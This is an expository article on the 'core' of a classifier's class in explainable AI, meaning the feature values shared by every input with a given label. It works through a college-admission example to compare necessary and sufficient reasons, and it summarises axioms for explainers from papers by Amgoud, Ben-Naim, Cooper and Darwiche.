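# The core of a classifier's decision: the features shared by all inputs with the same label, and their use in explanation

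## Classifiers, instances and two kinds of reason

In research on explainable artificial intelligence, the core of a class is the set of feature values shared by every input that receives that class. Suppose a college sorts applications with a program, and everyone the program admits has passed the entrance exam. Passing the exam is then part of the core of "admit", and no applicant can be admitted without it. An explanation built from the core therefore states conditions that were necessary for the program's decision. The logic-based explanations that researchers have studied most instead state conditions that were sufficient for the decision but may not have been necessary.

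### Features, instances and classes

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns a label. The description consists of features, such as "entrance exam" or "work experience", each with a value. A literal is a feature paired with one of its values, such as (entrance exam, passed), or E=1 for short. An instance is a complete description, with exactly one literal for each feature. The feature space is the set of all possible instances.

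The size of the feature space is the product of the number of values each feature can take. Four yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 instances. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin. Its features are gills, teeth and beak, with two values each, and length, with three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 instances. Thirty yes/no features give more than a billion.

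These instances are all the combinations the features allow, so an animal with gills, many teeth and a beak is one of the 24 whether or not such an animal ever lived. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, the paper that set out the notion of the core, Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) explicitly assume that every instance that can be put together from the features counts as a reasonable case. This assumption is strong because any statement about "every instance" must then hold for the impossible animals as well.

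A classifier is a function from the feature space to a set of at least two classes. It gives each instance exactly one class. "Class" means both the label and the set of instances that receive it. Amgoud and Ben-Naim also require every class to contain at least one instance, so no class can fill the whole feature space.

In the seminar *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers*, Amgoud (2021) distinguished two ways of explaining a model. The first retraces the model's internal steps. Its explanations are certain but hard for non-experts to follow, and it does not work for models such as deep neural networks. The second relates inputs to outputs and works for any model. The core belongs to the second approach, because its definition does not refer to the inside of the classifier. Two classifiers that agree on every instance therefore have the same core, even if one is a page of rules and the other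 a neural network.

### A classifier for college admission

A small example from Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, is enough to show most of what matters about the core. It has four yes/no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has work experience (W) and has good grades (G). Darwiche and Hirth did not begin with a rule. They began with a Bayesian network, a model that works with probabilities, and used an existing algorithm to turn it into a decision diagram that gives the same answer on every instance. The diagram amounts to this:

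admit if and only if E and (not F, or W, or G).

The classifier admits applicants who passed the exam and have at least one of three other features: an earlier application, work experience or good grades. Of the 16 possible applicants, 8 failed the exam, and the classifier denies them all. Of the 8 who passed, it denies only the first-time applicant with neither work experience nor good grades. It therefore admits 7 applicants and denies 9.

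A formula that is true of exactly the instances of one class is a class formula. The one above is the class formula for Admit, and its negation is the class formula for Deny. For classifiers with more classes and with features that take many values, Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use one formula per class, chosen so that each instance satisfies exactly one of them. (Their own admission example has a fifth feature, a rich hometown, and a different rule, so its results do not carry over to this one.)

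### What was enough

A sufficient reason for a class is a set of literals that guarantees the class whatever values the other features take. For example, {E=1, F=0, G=1} is a sufficient reason for Admit, because the classifier admits both instances that contain it, one with work experience and one without. The good grades are unnecessary, since the classifier admits anyone who passed the exam and has applied before. {E=1, F=0} is therefore also sufficient, and it is minimal because neither literal alone guarantees admission.

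Marques-Silva notes that one can check whether a sufficient reason is minimal by removing each literal in turn and testing whether the remaining set is still sufficient. Smaller sets need no separate test, because adding literals of the same instance to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient. If any smaller set were sufficient, some set lacking just one literal would be too. For a reason with ten literals, this takes ten tests instead of the 1,023 needed to check every smaller set.

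The minimal sufficient reasons for Admit follow in two steps. Every sufficient reason for Admit must contain E=1, because any set without it fits some applicant who failed the exam, and the classifier denies all of those. On its own, though, E=1 is not sufficient, because of the one applicant who passed and still gets a denial, the one with F=1, W=0 and G=0. A sufficient reason has to rule this applicant out, so it must contain a literal that the applicant lacks. There are three of those: F=0, W=1 and G=1. Any one of them does the job, since everyone else who passed the exam gets in. The minimal sufficient reasons for Admit are therefore exactly

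- {E=1, F=0}: passed the exam and has applied before;
- {E=1, W=1}: passed the exam and has work experience;
- {E=1, G=1}: passed the exam and has good grades.

Deny has two, {E=0} and {F=1, W=0, G=0}. The second does not include the exam, so a first-time applicant without work experience or good grades is denied even after passing it.

One cannot always read such reasons off a classifier's rules. Amgoud and Ben-Naim present the same classifier as five rules, three of which lead to Admit. The preconditions of those three are {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, F=1, W=1} and {E=1, F=1, W=0, G=1}. Amgoud and Ben-Naim say that the three minimal reasons for Admit "correspond to" these preconditions, but they match only in number, not in content. The second and third preconditions contain F=1, although being a first-time applicant never helps anyone get in. F=1 is there only because these rules deal with applicants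 whom the first rule does not cover. The third contains W=0 for the same reason, although a lack of work experience does not count in an applicant's favour.

Decision trees, which classify an input by testing one feature after another, have the same defect. Marques-Silva gives a tree in which the path for one instance tests five features, although two of them are enough to determine the class. The number of unnecessary features tested can grow without limit as the total number of features grows, and Marques-Silva concludes that even models considered easy to read need formal explanations of this kind.

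### What the decision could not do without

A necessary reason for a class is a set of literals that every instance in the class satisfies. {E=1} is a necessary reason for Admit, since all seven admitted applicants passed the exam. It is not sufficient, because an applicant who passed the exam but has nothing else is not admitted. {E=1, G=1} is sufficient but not necessary, because some applicants are admitted with poor grades. No set of literals is both necessary and sufficient for Admit, since every sufficient reason contains E=1 and at least one other literal that some admitted applicant lacks.

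The two kinds of reason support different inferences. If an applicant has {E=1, G=1}, we can predict the decision without seeing the rest of the file. An applicant who lacks E=1 will be denied, but having E=1 is not enough on its own to determine the decision.

If a yes/no feature lacks one value, it has the other, but a feature with three or more values could have any of the rest. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a classifier that selects where to take a friend, based partly on whether the weather is hot, mild or freezing. It selects the beach only on hot days. The literal "hot" is therefore necessary for the beach, and its absence covers both mild and freezing weather.

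### One decision or a whole class

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one instance, such as why a particular applicant got in, while a global explanation concerns a class, such as what it generally takes to get in. In the seminar, Amgoud illustrated the difference with a classifier that predicts whether a person will go hiking. "It predicts no hike for this person because of a meeting" is a local explanation, and "it predicts a hike whenever the person is on vacation" is a global one.

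Whether a set of literals guarantees Admit does not depend on the applicant, so the minimal sufficient reasons for one applicant's admission are the class's minimal sufficient reasons that appear in that applicant's file. All seven admitted applicants have E=1; the table gives their other features.

| F | W | G | Minimal sufficient reasons for this admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | {E=1, F=0} |
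| 0 | 0 | 1 | {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, G=1} |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1}, {E=1, G=1} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | {E=1, G=1} |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | {E=1, W=1} |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | {E=1, W=1}, {E=1, G=1} |

Darwiche and Hirth call the applicant in the third row Greg and the one in the fifth row Susan. Greg has applied before and has work experience but no good grades, so there are two separate explanations for his admission. Susan is a first-time applicant with good grades and no work experience, so there is only one for hers. Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only in cases like Susan's, where they say the classifier admitted her because she passed the exam and has good grades. They don't use it for Greg, since either of two sets of literals would have been enough to admit him.

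Every decision has at least one minimal sufficient reason. The whole instance guarantees its own class, so we can find such a reason by removing literals from the instance until no more can be removed without losing that guarantee. In larger classifiers, the more common problem is that a single decision can have a very large number of minimal sufficient reasons.

A reason that is necessary for one decision, however, may not be necessary for every decision with the same label. If Susan had lacked good grades and the rest of her file had been the same, the classifier would have denied her, so in that sense her grades were necessary for her admission. Greg's case shows that good grades are not necessary for admission in general. A global necessary reason has to hold for every member of the class, and the core expresses this requirement.

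The names of these notions vary from paper to paper. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced the minimal sufficient reason for a decision as a "PI-explanation", after the prime implicants of logic. Other researchers call it an "abductive explanation".

"Necessary reason" is a less settled term. Darwiche and Ji use it for what others call a contrastive explanation: a minimal part of an instance that can be altered to change the decision while the rest stays fixed. When discussing whole classes, Amgoud and Cooper use "necessary reason" in the sense given above, but they use "sufficient reason" for values that lead to a different class. In their usage, E=0 is a sufficient reason against Admit.

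### Where the notion comes from

The core grew out of work on explaining a class by arguments for and against it. Leila Amgoud, of the computer science institute IRIT in Toulouse, presented a poster on this idea in 2020 and a conference paper, *Explaining black-box classification models with arguments*, in 2021. An argument for a class is a minimal sufficient reason. An argument against it is a minimal set of literals whose presence always leads to some other class. There are two arguments against Admit, {E=0} and {F=1, W=0, G=0}, the same sets that are sufficient for Deny. If every value of a feature except one is by itself an argument against a class, then the class requires the remaining value, which therefore belongs to the core. At the IJCAI conference in 2022, Amgoud and Ben-Naim named and defined these required literals, and distinguished explainers that return necessary reasons from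 those that return sufficient ones. At the AAMAS conference in May 2026, Amgoud and Cooper kept the definition, called the resulting explanations "global necessary reasons", and classed them as one of five types of counterfactual explanation, which describe how a decision could have come out differently.

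## How the core is built, and when it is empty

A literal is core to a class if every instance of the class contains it, and the core of the class is the set of all its core literals. Amgoud and Cooper write it as Core(c) for a class c. The literals that all members of a class contain are the intersection of those members, so

Core(c) = the intersection of all instances whose class is c.

One way to build the core is to start with any instance of the class and compare it with the others one at a time, each time deleting the literals that the new instance lacks. The core is the set of literals left after the last comparison. The order of the comparisons does not affect the result, and a deleted literal never comes back.

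Because the core is part of an instance, it never contains two values of the same feature. It is easier to show that a literal is not in the core than to show that it is, because a single instance of the class without the literal is enough to exclude it, while proving that it belongs requires showing that no such instance exists.

### The admitted and the denied

The college's classifier admits seven of the 16 possible applicants. The table takes them in turn and gives the literals that remain after each.

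| Admitted applicant | Literals still shared by all so far |
|---|---|
| E=1, F=0, W=0, G=0 | E=1, F=0, W=0, G=0 |
| E=1, F=0, W=0, G=1 | E=1, F=0, W=0 |
| E=1, F=0, W=1, G=0 | E=1, F=0 |
| E=1, F=0, W=1, G=1 | E=1, F=0 |
| E=1, F=1, W=0, G=1 | E=1 |
| E=1, F=1, W=1, G=0 | E=1 |
| E=1, F=1, W=1, G=1 | E=1 |

The core of Admit is therefore {E=1}. Starting with the first and last applicants in the table would have produced this set sooner, since passing the exam is the only feature they share. The other five would still have needed checking, because any of them might have failed the exam.

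For Deny, we start with the applicant who has E=0, F=0, W=0 and G=0. The classifier also denies the applicant who differs from this one only in having good grades, so we remove G=0. We remove W=0 and F=0 because it also denies the applicant who differs only in having work experience and the one who differs only in applying for the first time. That leaves {E=0}, which all eight applicants who failed the exam share. The ninth denied applicant passed the exam, so we remove E=0 too, and the core of Deny is empty.

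The minimal sufficient reasons for a class also give its core, because a literal is core exactly when it appears in all of them. Suppose a sufficient reason lacks some core literal. Then some instance contains the whole reason but has a different value for that literal's feature. The reason guarantees that this instance belongs to the class, which is impossible because every instance of the class contains all the core literals. Conversely, every instance of the class contains at least one minimal sufficient reason, so a literal that appears in all of these reasons appears in every instance of the class. E=1 is the only literal common to the three minimal sufficient reasons for Admit, and the two for Deny have no literal in common.

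### The effect of a single instance

Eight of the nine denied applicants failed the exam, but E=0 is not in the core of Deny because the ninth passed. Suppose the college had started with a simpler rule and admitted everyone who passed and no one else. The core of Admit would have been {E=1} and the core of Deny {E=0}. If the college then denied the first-time applicant who passed but has nothing else to offer, the core of Admit would stay the same, but the core of Deny would become empty.

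When one instance moves from one class to another, the class it joins can only lose core literals and the class it leaves can only gain them. The class it joins loses every core literal that the new instance lacks, however large the class is. With 30 yes/no features, 536,870,912 instances have E=0. If these instances make up one class, adding a single instance with E=1 removes E=0 from its core. The core therefore excludes a literal that all but one of the members have, just as it excludes one that only half of them have. The exception counts even if no such applicant ever applies, because the core is defined over the whole feature space.

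If a class has just one instance, its core is that whole instance. Amgoud and Cooper give an example with two yes/no features, f1 and f2, and three classes. The first class contains only (0, 0) and the third only (1, 1), so each has a core of two literals, the most that two features allow. The second class contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ on both features, so its core is empty even though it has only two instances.

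### Literals that matter without being core

Good grades are not core to Admit, but they clearly affect it. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call this weaker connection relevance. A literal is relevant to a class if some instance of the class contains it and changing only that feature to some other value would move the instance out of the class.

G=1 is relevant to Admit because Susan would not have been admitted without it, but it is not core because Greg was admitted without it. For each literal, the next table shows how many admitted applicants have it and how many of those the classifier would deny if only that feature were different.

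| Literal | Admitted applicants who have it | Of these, denied after the change |
|---|---|---|
| E=1 | 7 | 7 |
| E=0 | 0 | 0 |
| F=0 | 4 | 1 |
| F=1 | 3 | 0 |
| W=1 | 4 | 1 |
| W=0 | 3 | 0 |
| G=1 | 4 | 1 |
| G=0 | 3 | 0 |

A literal is core if the first number is 7, the size of the class, and relevant if the second number is at least 1. Four literals are relevant to Admit, and only one of them is core. F=1 is not relevant, which fits the earlier observation that being a first-time applicant never helps anyone get in.

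Every core literal is relevant. If a literal is core to a class, every instance of the class contains it, so changing that feature to any other value gives an instance outside the class. Such a change is always possible because the class has at least one instance and the feature has at least one other value. This result is stronger than relevance requires, because it holds for every instance of the class and every other value of the feature. That is why both numbers for E=1 are 7.

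When features have more than two values, relevance can be a much weaker condition than coreness. In Amgoud and Cooper's example of choosing where to take a friend, the classifier selects the mountain if it is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. "Mild" is relevant to the mountain because the classifier selects the beach if it is hot instead and the friend still likes climbing. "Mild" is not core because the classifier also selects the mountain when it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. All four literals in these two instances are relevant to the mountain, but the instances share none of them.

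A class can have an empty core even when every feature affects the decision for every instance. Suppose a classifier has three yes/no features and returns "odd" when an odd number of them are 1. The instances of this class are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Changing any one feature in any of these instances makes the number of 1s even, which changes the class. All six literals are therefore relevant, but none is core, because each feature is 1 in some of the instances and 0 in others.

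### How large a class with a core can be

Each core literal limits how much of the feature space a class can fill. Suppose the core has k literals, on features with d1, ..., dk possible values. Sort all instances into groups by their values on those k features. There are d1 × ... × dk groups, and they are all the same size, because the remaining features combine in the same number of ways in each. Every instance of the class has the core's value on each of the k features, so the whole class lies inside one group. It therefore fills at most

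1/(d1 × ... × dk)

of the feature space.

For yes/no features, one core literal limits the class to half of the feature space, two limit it to a quarter, and ten to 1/1,024. For a pixel with 256 possible values, one core literal limits the class to 1/256 of the space. Conversely, a class that fills a tenth of a yes/no feature space has at most three core literals, because a fourth would limit it to a sixteenth.

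A class with more than half of a yes/no feature space therefore has an empty core. Deny has 9 of the 16 applicants, so counting them would have been enough to show that its core is empty, without intersecting them. Admit has 7, and its one core literal limits it to at most 8. Darwiche and Hirth also describe a second college classifier, which has a fifth feature and treats a rich hometown as one more alternative to an earlier application, work experience or good grades. It admits 15 of 32 possible applicants, and the core of Admit is still {E=1}. Adding more alternatives of this kind would bring the admitted share closer to one half without reaching it.

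A class reaches the bound exactly when it fills its whole group, meaning its core literals are both necessary for the class and enough to guarantee it. The beach, for example, has one core literal, "hot", on a feature with three values. The classifier selects the beach for all the hot instances, 3 of the 9, whatever the friend likes to do.

A small class can also have an empty core. In the same example, the cinema class has 4 of the 9 instances, more than a third, so its core must be empty. The mountain class has only 2, less than a third, but its core is also empty.

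Most possible classes have an empty core. There are 65,534 ways to divide the 16 applicants between Admit and Deny so that each class has at least one. For a literal to be core to Admit, all the admitted applicants must come from the 8 who have it, which leaves 255 possible sets of applicants to admit. There are eight literals, so at most 8 × 255 = 2,040 of the divisions, or about 3%, give Admit a core. With five yes/no features instead of four, the share falls below 1 in 6,500. This suggests that a core seldom arises by accident. But nobody designs an admissions program by dividing the applicants at random, and a rule that no one gets in without the exam puts a literal in the core on purpose.

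### When every class has a core

The size bound applies to each class separately. Another limit applies to all the classes together, because they must cover the whole feature space. If every class has a non-empty core, then there is at least one feature for which each value is core to some class.

To prove it, we pick one core literal from each class and suppose that no feature has all its values among the picked literals. Then every feature has at least one value that wasn't picked, and choosing one such value for each feature gives an instance. This instance lacks the core literal picked for each class, so it belongs to no class. But a classifier gives every instance a class, so some feature must have all its values among the picked literals.

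A class's core cannot contain two values of the same feature, so the values of the feature in question must belong to the cores of different classes. There must then be at least as many classes as the feature has values. If every feature has more values than there are classes, at least one core is empty. For example, if a classifier answers only "yes" or "no" and each of its features has three or more values, the core of at least one answer is empty.

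Two classes can both have a core only when a single feature decides the class. That feature must have exactly two values, one core to each class, so that its value alone determines which class an instance belongs to. If the decision also depends on another feature, at least one of the two cores is empty. The college considers more than the exam, and the exam is core to Admit, so Deny cannot have a core.

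A classifier with more classes can have more non-empty cores. Suppose the college denied everyone who failed the exam, admitted those who passed and had good grades, and interviewed those who passed but had poor grades. The core of "deny" would be {E=0}, the core of "admit" would be {E=1, G=1}, and the core of "interview" would be {E=1, G=0}. All three are non-empty, and each value of E is in at least one core, as the limit requires.

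The example of where to take a friend has three classes, and each feature has three values. All three cores could be non-empty only if each value of one feature led to a different place, such as hot weather to the beach, mild weather to the mountain and freezing weather to the cinema. The classifier's decision also depends on the friend's favourite activity, so at least one core must be empty, and two are.

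A class can have an empty core even when the condition is met. In Amgoud and Cooper's example with two yes/no features and three classes, the value 0 of f1 is core to the first class and the value 1 is core to the third. The same is true of f2, but the second class has an empty core.

### Necessary conditions of other kinds

When a label's core is empty, no single feature value is necessary for that label, but other conditions can be. The mountain's core is empty, yet the classifier never selects the mountain on a hot day or for a friend who prefers reading. "Not hot" and "not reading" are therefore both necessary for the mountain. Neither is a literal, because each allows two values of its feature. Amgoud and Cooper express the same facts by listing {hot} and {reading} among the sets of literals that are sufficient to rule out the mountain.

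Necessary conditions can also relate one feature to another. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. They define a global necessary reason as a condition that every instance of the class satisfies. Their conditions join simple statements with "and". A statement can give a feature a value, as a literal does, or it can state that two features have the same value or different values. For example, if a classifier returns 1 exactly when two yes/no features, f1 and f2, agree, the instances of class 1 are (0, 0) and (1, 1). These share no literal, so the core is empty, but the condition f1 = f2 is still necessary for the class, and here it is also sufficient.

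The wider language can also make a nonempty core more specific. One of Darwiche and Hirth's examples has three yes/no features, X, Y and Z, and a classifier that gives a positive decision when Z is 1 and X and Y are equal. The core of the positive class is {Z=1}, which four of the eight instances satisfy. Adding X = Y leaves only the two instances in the class.

In this language too, each class has a single strongest necessary condition, though it can be written in different ways. Calautti and colleagues point out that joining two necessary conditions with "and" gives another necessary condition. One can therefore keep adding necessary conditions until no new ones are left, just as the core collects every literal that the class's instances share.

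Some classes have no informative condition even of this wider kind. Two yes/no features agree in exactly half of the feature space and differ in the other half, so the size bound of one half still applies. No such condition holds for every member of a class that fills more than half of the space, such as Deny, which has 9 of the 16 applicants. The "odd" class has no such condition either, although it fills exactly half.

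Stating a necessary condition for Deny requires "or": every denied applicant failed the exam or was applying for the first time. Calautti and colleagues considered allowing "or" but decided against it. With "or", one could describe any class exactly by listing all its instances, but the list could grow exponentially with the number of features, and a person could hardly read it.

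## Why an explanation drawn from the core is necessary

A set of literals is necessary for a class if every instance that receives the class contains all of them. Amgoud and Ben-Naim state that the sets with this property are exactly the subsets of the core. Every explanation drawn from the core is therefore a necessary condition for the decision, and a set with any literal from outside the core is not.

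Amgoud and Ben-Naim give no proof, but a short one is enough. Suppose a set S of literals is necessary for class c. If some instance of c lacked a literal in S, it would lack part of S and still receive c, which contradicts the necessity of S. Every instance of c therefore contains every literal in S, so S is a subset of Core(c).

Conversely, suppose S is a subset of Core(c). Every instance of c has all the core literals, and therefore every literal in S. So an instance that lacks a literal of S is not in c, which means S is necessary.

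A core of k literals has 2^k subsets, so a class with three core literals has eight necessary sets. One of these is always the empty set, which is trivially necessary because it contains no literals that an instance could lack. Calautti and colleagues point out that the empty condition is also necessary for every class in their wider language, and that it gives no useful information.

The proof also shows that a set is necessary exactly when each of its literals is necessary on its own. The same is not true of sufficiency. For example, {E=1, G=1} guarantees admission to the college, although neither passing the exam nor having good grades is enough by itself. Dropping a literal from a sufficient reason can therefore make it insufficient, whereas a necessary set that loses a literal is still necessary, but less informative.

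### Three ways to report the core

An explainer takes a classifier and a class, and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a set of literals. Amgoud and Ben-Naim define three explainers that return only necessary sets:

- the "all-counterfactual" explainer returns every subset of the core;
- the "min-counterfactual" explainer returns the smallest non-empty subsets, which are the core literals taken one at a time;
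- the "max-counterfactual" explainer returns a single explanation, the whole core.

The table gives their answers for the college's two classes. The answers hardly differ because Admit has only one core literal. The last column therefore adds the college that interviews applicants with poor grades, where the core of "admit" is {E=1, G=1}. ∅ means an explanation with no literals.

| Explainer | Admit | Deny | "Admit" at the college with interviews |
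|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | ∅ and {E=1} | ∅ | ∅, {E=1}, {G=1} and {E=1, G=1} |
| Smallest non-empty subsets | {E=1} | no explanation | {E=1} and {G=1} |
| Whole core | {E=1} | ∅ | {E=1, G=1} |

For Deny, returning one empty explanation is formally different from returning no explanation, and some of the axioms below depend on this difference. In practice, both tell us only that the core is empty.

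The last column shows how such a list can be misread. In a list of sufficient reasons, any one reason is enough, so a reader could take {E=1} and {G=1} as alternatives when an applicant needs both. The whole-core explainer avoids this by putting all the requirements in one set.

Calautti and colleagues would call the whole core "minimal", although it is the largest necessary set. This is because they compare conditions by how many instances satisfy them, and each added literal lowers that number. A necessary condition covers the whole class and usually some instances outside it. They consider it more informative when it covers fewer of those outside instances.

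### The axioms

Amgoud and Ben-Naim compare explainers by which axioms, or properties, each one satisfies. In the table, Exp(c) is the set of explanations an explainer returns for class c, S is any explanation in that set, and x is an instance. Rel(c) is the set of literals relevant to c, where a literal is relevant if changing it can take some instance out of the class.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
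|---|---|---|
| Success | There is always at least one explanation. | Exp(c) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. | S ≠ ∅ |
| Coreness | Explanations contain only core literals. | S ⊆ Core(c) |
| Completeness | Every core literal appears in some explanation. | Core(c) ⊆ the union of all S in Exp(c) |
| Exhaustivity | Every relevant literal appears in some explanation. | Rel(c) ⊆ the union of all S in Exp(c) |
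| Feasibility | Every explanation fits some instance of the class. | S ⊆ x for some x in c |
| Representativity | Every instance of the class contains an explanation. | for every x in c, some S in Exp(c) has S ⊆ x |
| Coherence | Explanations of different classes never fit the same instance. | if c ≠ c′, S is in Exp(c) and S′ is in Exp(c′), then no x has S ∪ S′ ⊆ x |
| Irreducibility | Without any one of its literals, an explanation fits some instance outside the class. | for every literal l in S, some x outside c has S \ {l} ⊆ x |

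Non-Triviality is Amgoud and Cooper's name for the axiom called Explainability in the 2022 paper. Their explainers take an instance x instead of a class, so they write the axioms in terms of Exp(x). Their Feasibility is stricter than the earlier axiom of the same name, because an explanation must be part of the instance it explains: S ⊆ x for every S in Exp(x). They also add Equivalence, which requires that Exp(x) = Exp(y) whenever x and y have the same class. An explainer that uses only the class satisfies Equivalence automatically.

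The next table gives Amgoud and Ben-Naim's results for the three core explainers and for the explainer that returns all minimal sufficient reasons of a class.

| Axiom | All subsets | Smallest non-empty subsets | Whole core | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Non-Triviality | no | yes | no | yes |
| Coreness | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Completeness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
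| Exhaustivity | no | no | no | yes |
| Feasibility | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representativity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Coherence | no | no | no | yes |
| Irreducibility | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No explainer could have "yes" in every row, because Coreness and Exhaustivity conflict. Good grades (G=1) are relevant to Admit but not core to it, so Exhaustivity requires G=1 to appear in some explanation of Admit and Coreness forbids it. An explainer that satisfies both Coreness and Completeness uses exactly the core literals. The minimal sufficient reasons use exactly the relevant literals, which for Admit are E=1, F=0, W=1 and G=1.

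Irreducibility is meant to keep unnecessary information out of explanations. It does this for sufficient reasons, ruling out {E=1, F=1, W=1} because F=1 adds nothing, but not for necessary reasons. If we take any instance of the class and change one core literal, the new instance is outside the class and still contains the rest of the core. Every subset of the core is therefore irreducible, even a whole core of ten literals, each of which is already necessary on its own.

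### Which explainers return only necessary reasons

A global necessary reason is a non-empty set of literals that is necessary for a class. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies Coreness and Non-Triviality if and only if it returns only global necessary reasons.

An explainer satisfies both Coreness and Non-Triviality exactly when every explanation it returns is a global necessary reason. If it satisfies both axioms, any explanation it returns for an instance of class c is a subset of Core(c) by Coreness, and is therefore necessary for c. The explanation is also non-empty by Non-Triviality, so it is a global necessary reason. Conversely, if an explainer returns only global necessary reasons, none of them is empty, so it satisfies Non-Triviality. Each is also necessary for its class, and therefore a subset of the core, so the explainer satisfies Coreness.

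The theorem describes a family of explainers. The largest member returns all the non-empty subsets of the core. The smallest member never returns anything, so it cannot violate either axiom. The family also contains the explainer that returns the smallest non-empty subsets. Amgoud and Cooper include the explainer that returns the whole core, but this is right only for classes with a non-empty core. For Deny, it returns the empty explanation, which violates Non-Triviality, as the 2022 paper notes.

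This theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since Coreness explicitly refers to the core. A more informative argument starts from Equivalence and the stricter Feasibility, neither of which refers to the core. Suppose an explainer satisfies both and returns S for some admitted applicant. By Equivalence, it also returns S for every other admitted applicant. By Feasibility, S is then part of every admitted applicant's file, so all literals in S are core to Admit.

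A college might require that all applicants with the same decision get the same explanations, and that each explanation mention only facts from the applicant's own file. Even if the college has never heard of the core, these two rules allow only explanations that are subsets of it. If the college also rules out empty explanations, every explanation it gives is a global necessary reason.

However, an explainer can satisfy Coreness without satisfying Equivalence. For example, it could return {E=1} for Susan and nothing for Greg, although the classifier admitted both.

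### Why no explainer always gives a necessary reason

Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness are each easy to satisfy, but no explainer satisfies all three for every classifier. One class with an empty core, such as Deny, is enough to prove this. Success requires the explainer to return some explanation for Deny. Coreness requires that explanation to be a subset of the core. Since the core is empty, the explanation is empty too, which violates Non-Triviality.

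Two of the denied applicants differ on every feature. One failed the exam but has applied before and has work experience and good grades. The other passed the exam but is a first-time applicant with no work experience and poor grades. No fact in their files is true of both, so any explanation that is the same for both and uses only facts from their files must be empty. Amgoud and Cooper use such a pair to prove that Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility are also incompatible.

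Both results concern explainers that must work for every classifier. At the college with interviews, each of the three classes has a non-empty core, so the whole-core explainer satisfies Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness. When there are only two classes, they rarely both have a non-empty core, because that requires a single feature to decide the class.

An explainer for classifiers in general has to give up one of the three axioms.

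The explainer that returns the smallest non-empty subsets of the core violates Success. It has no explanation for Deny, so the 9 of 16 possible applicants whom the college refuses get none. When the classifier chooses where to take a friend, 6 of the 9 instances get no explanation, because neither the mountain nor the cinema has a core. Amgoud and Ben-Naim justify Success with the example of a customer who has been refused a loan, and the refused applicants are in a similar position.

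The core of Admit can partly make up for this. Eight of the nine denied applicants lack E=1, so they can learn that they did not meet a requirement for admission. The ninth passed the exam and meets every requirement in the core of Admit, so neither core explains that denial.

The whole-core explainer gives up Non-Triviality by returning ∅ for the same nine applicants. This formally satisfies Success, but the empty set is a subset of every file, including those of the admitted applicants, so it cannot explain why the decision was Deny instead of Admit.

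If we give up Coreness, an explainer can return the minimal sufficient reasons for Deny, {E=0} and {F=1, W=0, G=0}. Each denied applicant has at least one of them, and neither is empty. But neither is necessary for denial. An applicant who failed the exam and is told {E=0} might conclude that passing would have led to admission, but the classifier would still deny a first-time applicant with no work experience and poor grades.

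Amgoud and Cooper offer another option without Coreness: listing the sets of literals that rule a class out. For Deny, these include {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} and {E=1, G=1}. The list is the same for everyone in the class, and it is never empty, because every class excludes at least one instance, and that instance's full set of literals rules the class out. But the list violates Feasibility, since each set must contain a literal that is absent from the denied applicant's file. A further option is to give up Equivalence as well and look for reasons that are necessary only for one applicant's decision.

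### The axioms that lead to sufficient reasons

Coherence matters most for explainers that return sufficient reasons. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) illustrate this with a dataset of 101 zoo animals. All the animals that give milk are mammals, and all those with feathers are birds. An explainer that uses only these animals may therefore return "gives milk" as sufficient for mammal and "has feathers" as sufficient for bird. No animal in the dataset has both features, but the feature space includes one that does, and the two explanations would assign it to different classes.

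When the explainer takes the whole feature space into account, Coherence and Representativity together ensure that every explanation is sufficient. Suppose the explainer returns S for class c, but some instance x contains S and belongs to a different class c′. By Representativity, x also contains an explanation S′ of c′. Then x contains explanations of two different classes, which violates Coherence. Every instance that contains S must therefore belong to c. Feasibility also requires that at least one instance contain S, which excludes impossible sets such as {E=1, E=0}.

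An explainer that satisfies these three axioms returns only sufficient reasons, but they may not be minimal. For example, the preconditions of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's five admission rules satisfy all three axioms, but one precondition, {E=1, F=1, W=1}, includes the superfluous literal F=1. Irreducibility excludes such cases by requiring that an explanation no longer be sufficient if any literal is dropped.

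From this Amgoud and Ben-Naim conclude that the only explainer satisfying Irreducibility, Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence is the one that returns all the minimal sufficient reasons of a class. The argument above proves something slightly weaker, that any explainer that satisfies all four returns only minimal sufficient reasons. In some cases such an explainer can leave one out.

Take three yes/no features, p, q and r, and a class that contains an instance if p=1 and q=1, or if p=0 and r=1. The class has three minimal sufficient reasons:

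- {p=1, q=1};
- {p=0, r=1};
- {q=1, r=1}, which works because p is either 1 or 0, and the instance is in the class in both cases.

Every instance of the class contains {p=1, q=1} or {p=0, r=1}. An explainer can therefore omit {q=1, r=1} and still satisfy Representativity, and the omission cannot violate the other three axioms. So the explainer that returns all the minimal sufficient reasons is the largest one that satisfies these four axioms, but not the only one. For explainers that work from a dataset, Amgoud and colleagues state the corresponding result in this weaker form, that an explainer satisfying the relevant axioms returns some or all of the minimal reasons.

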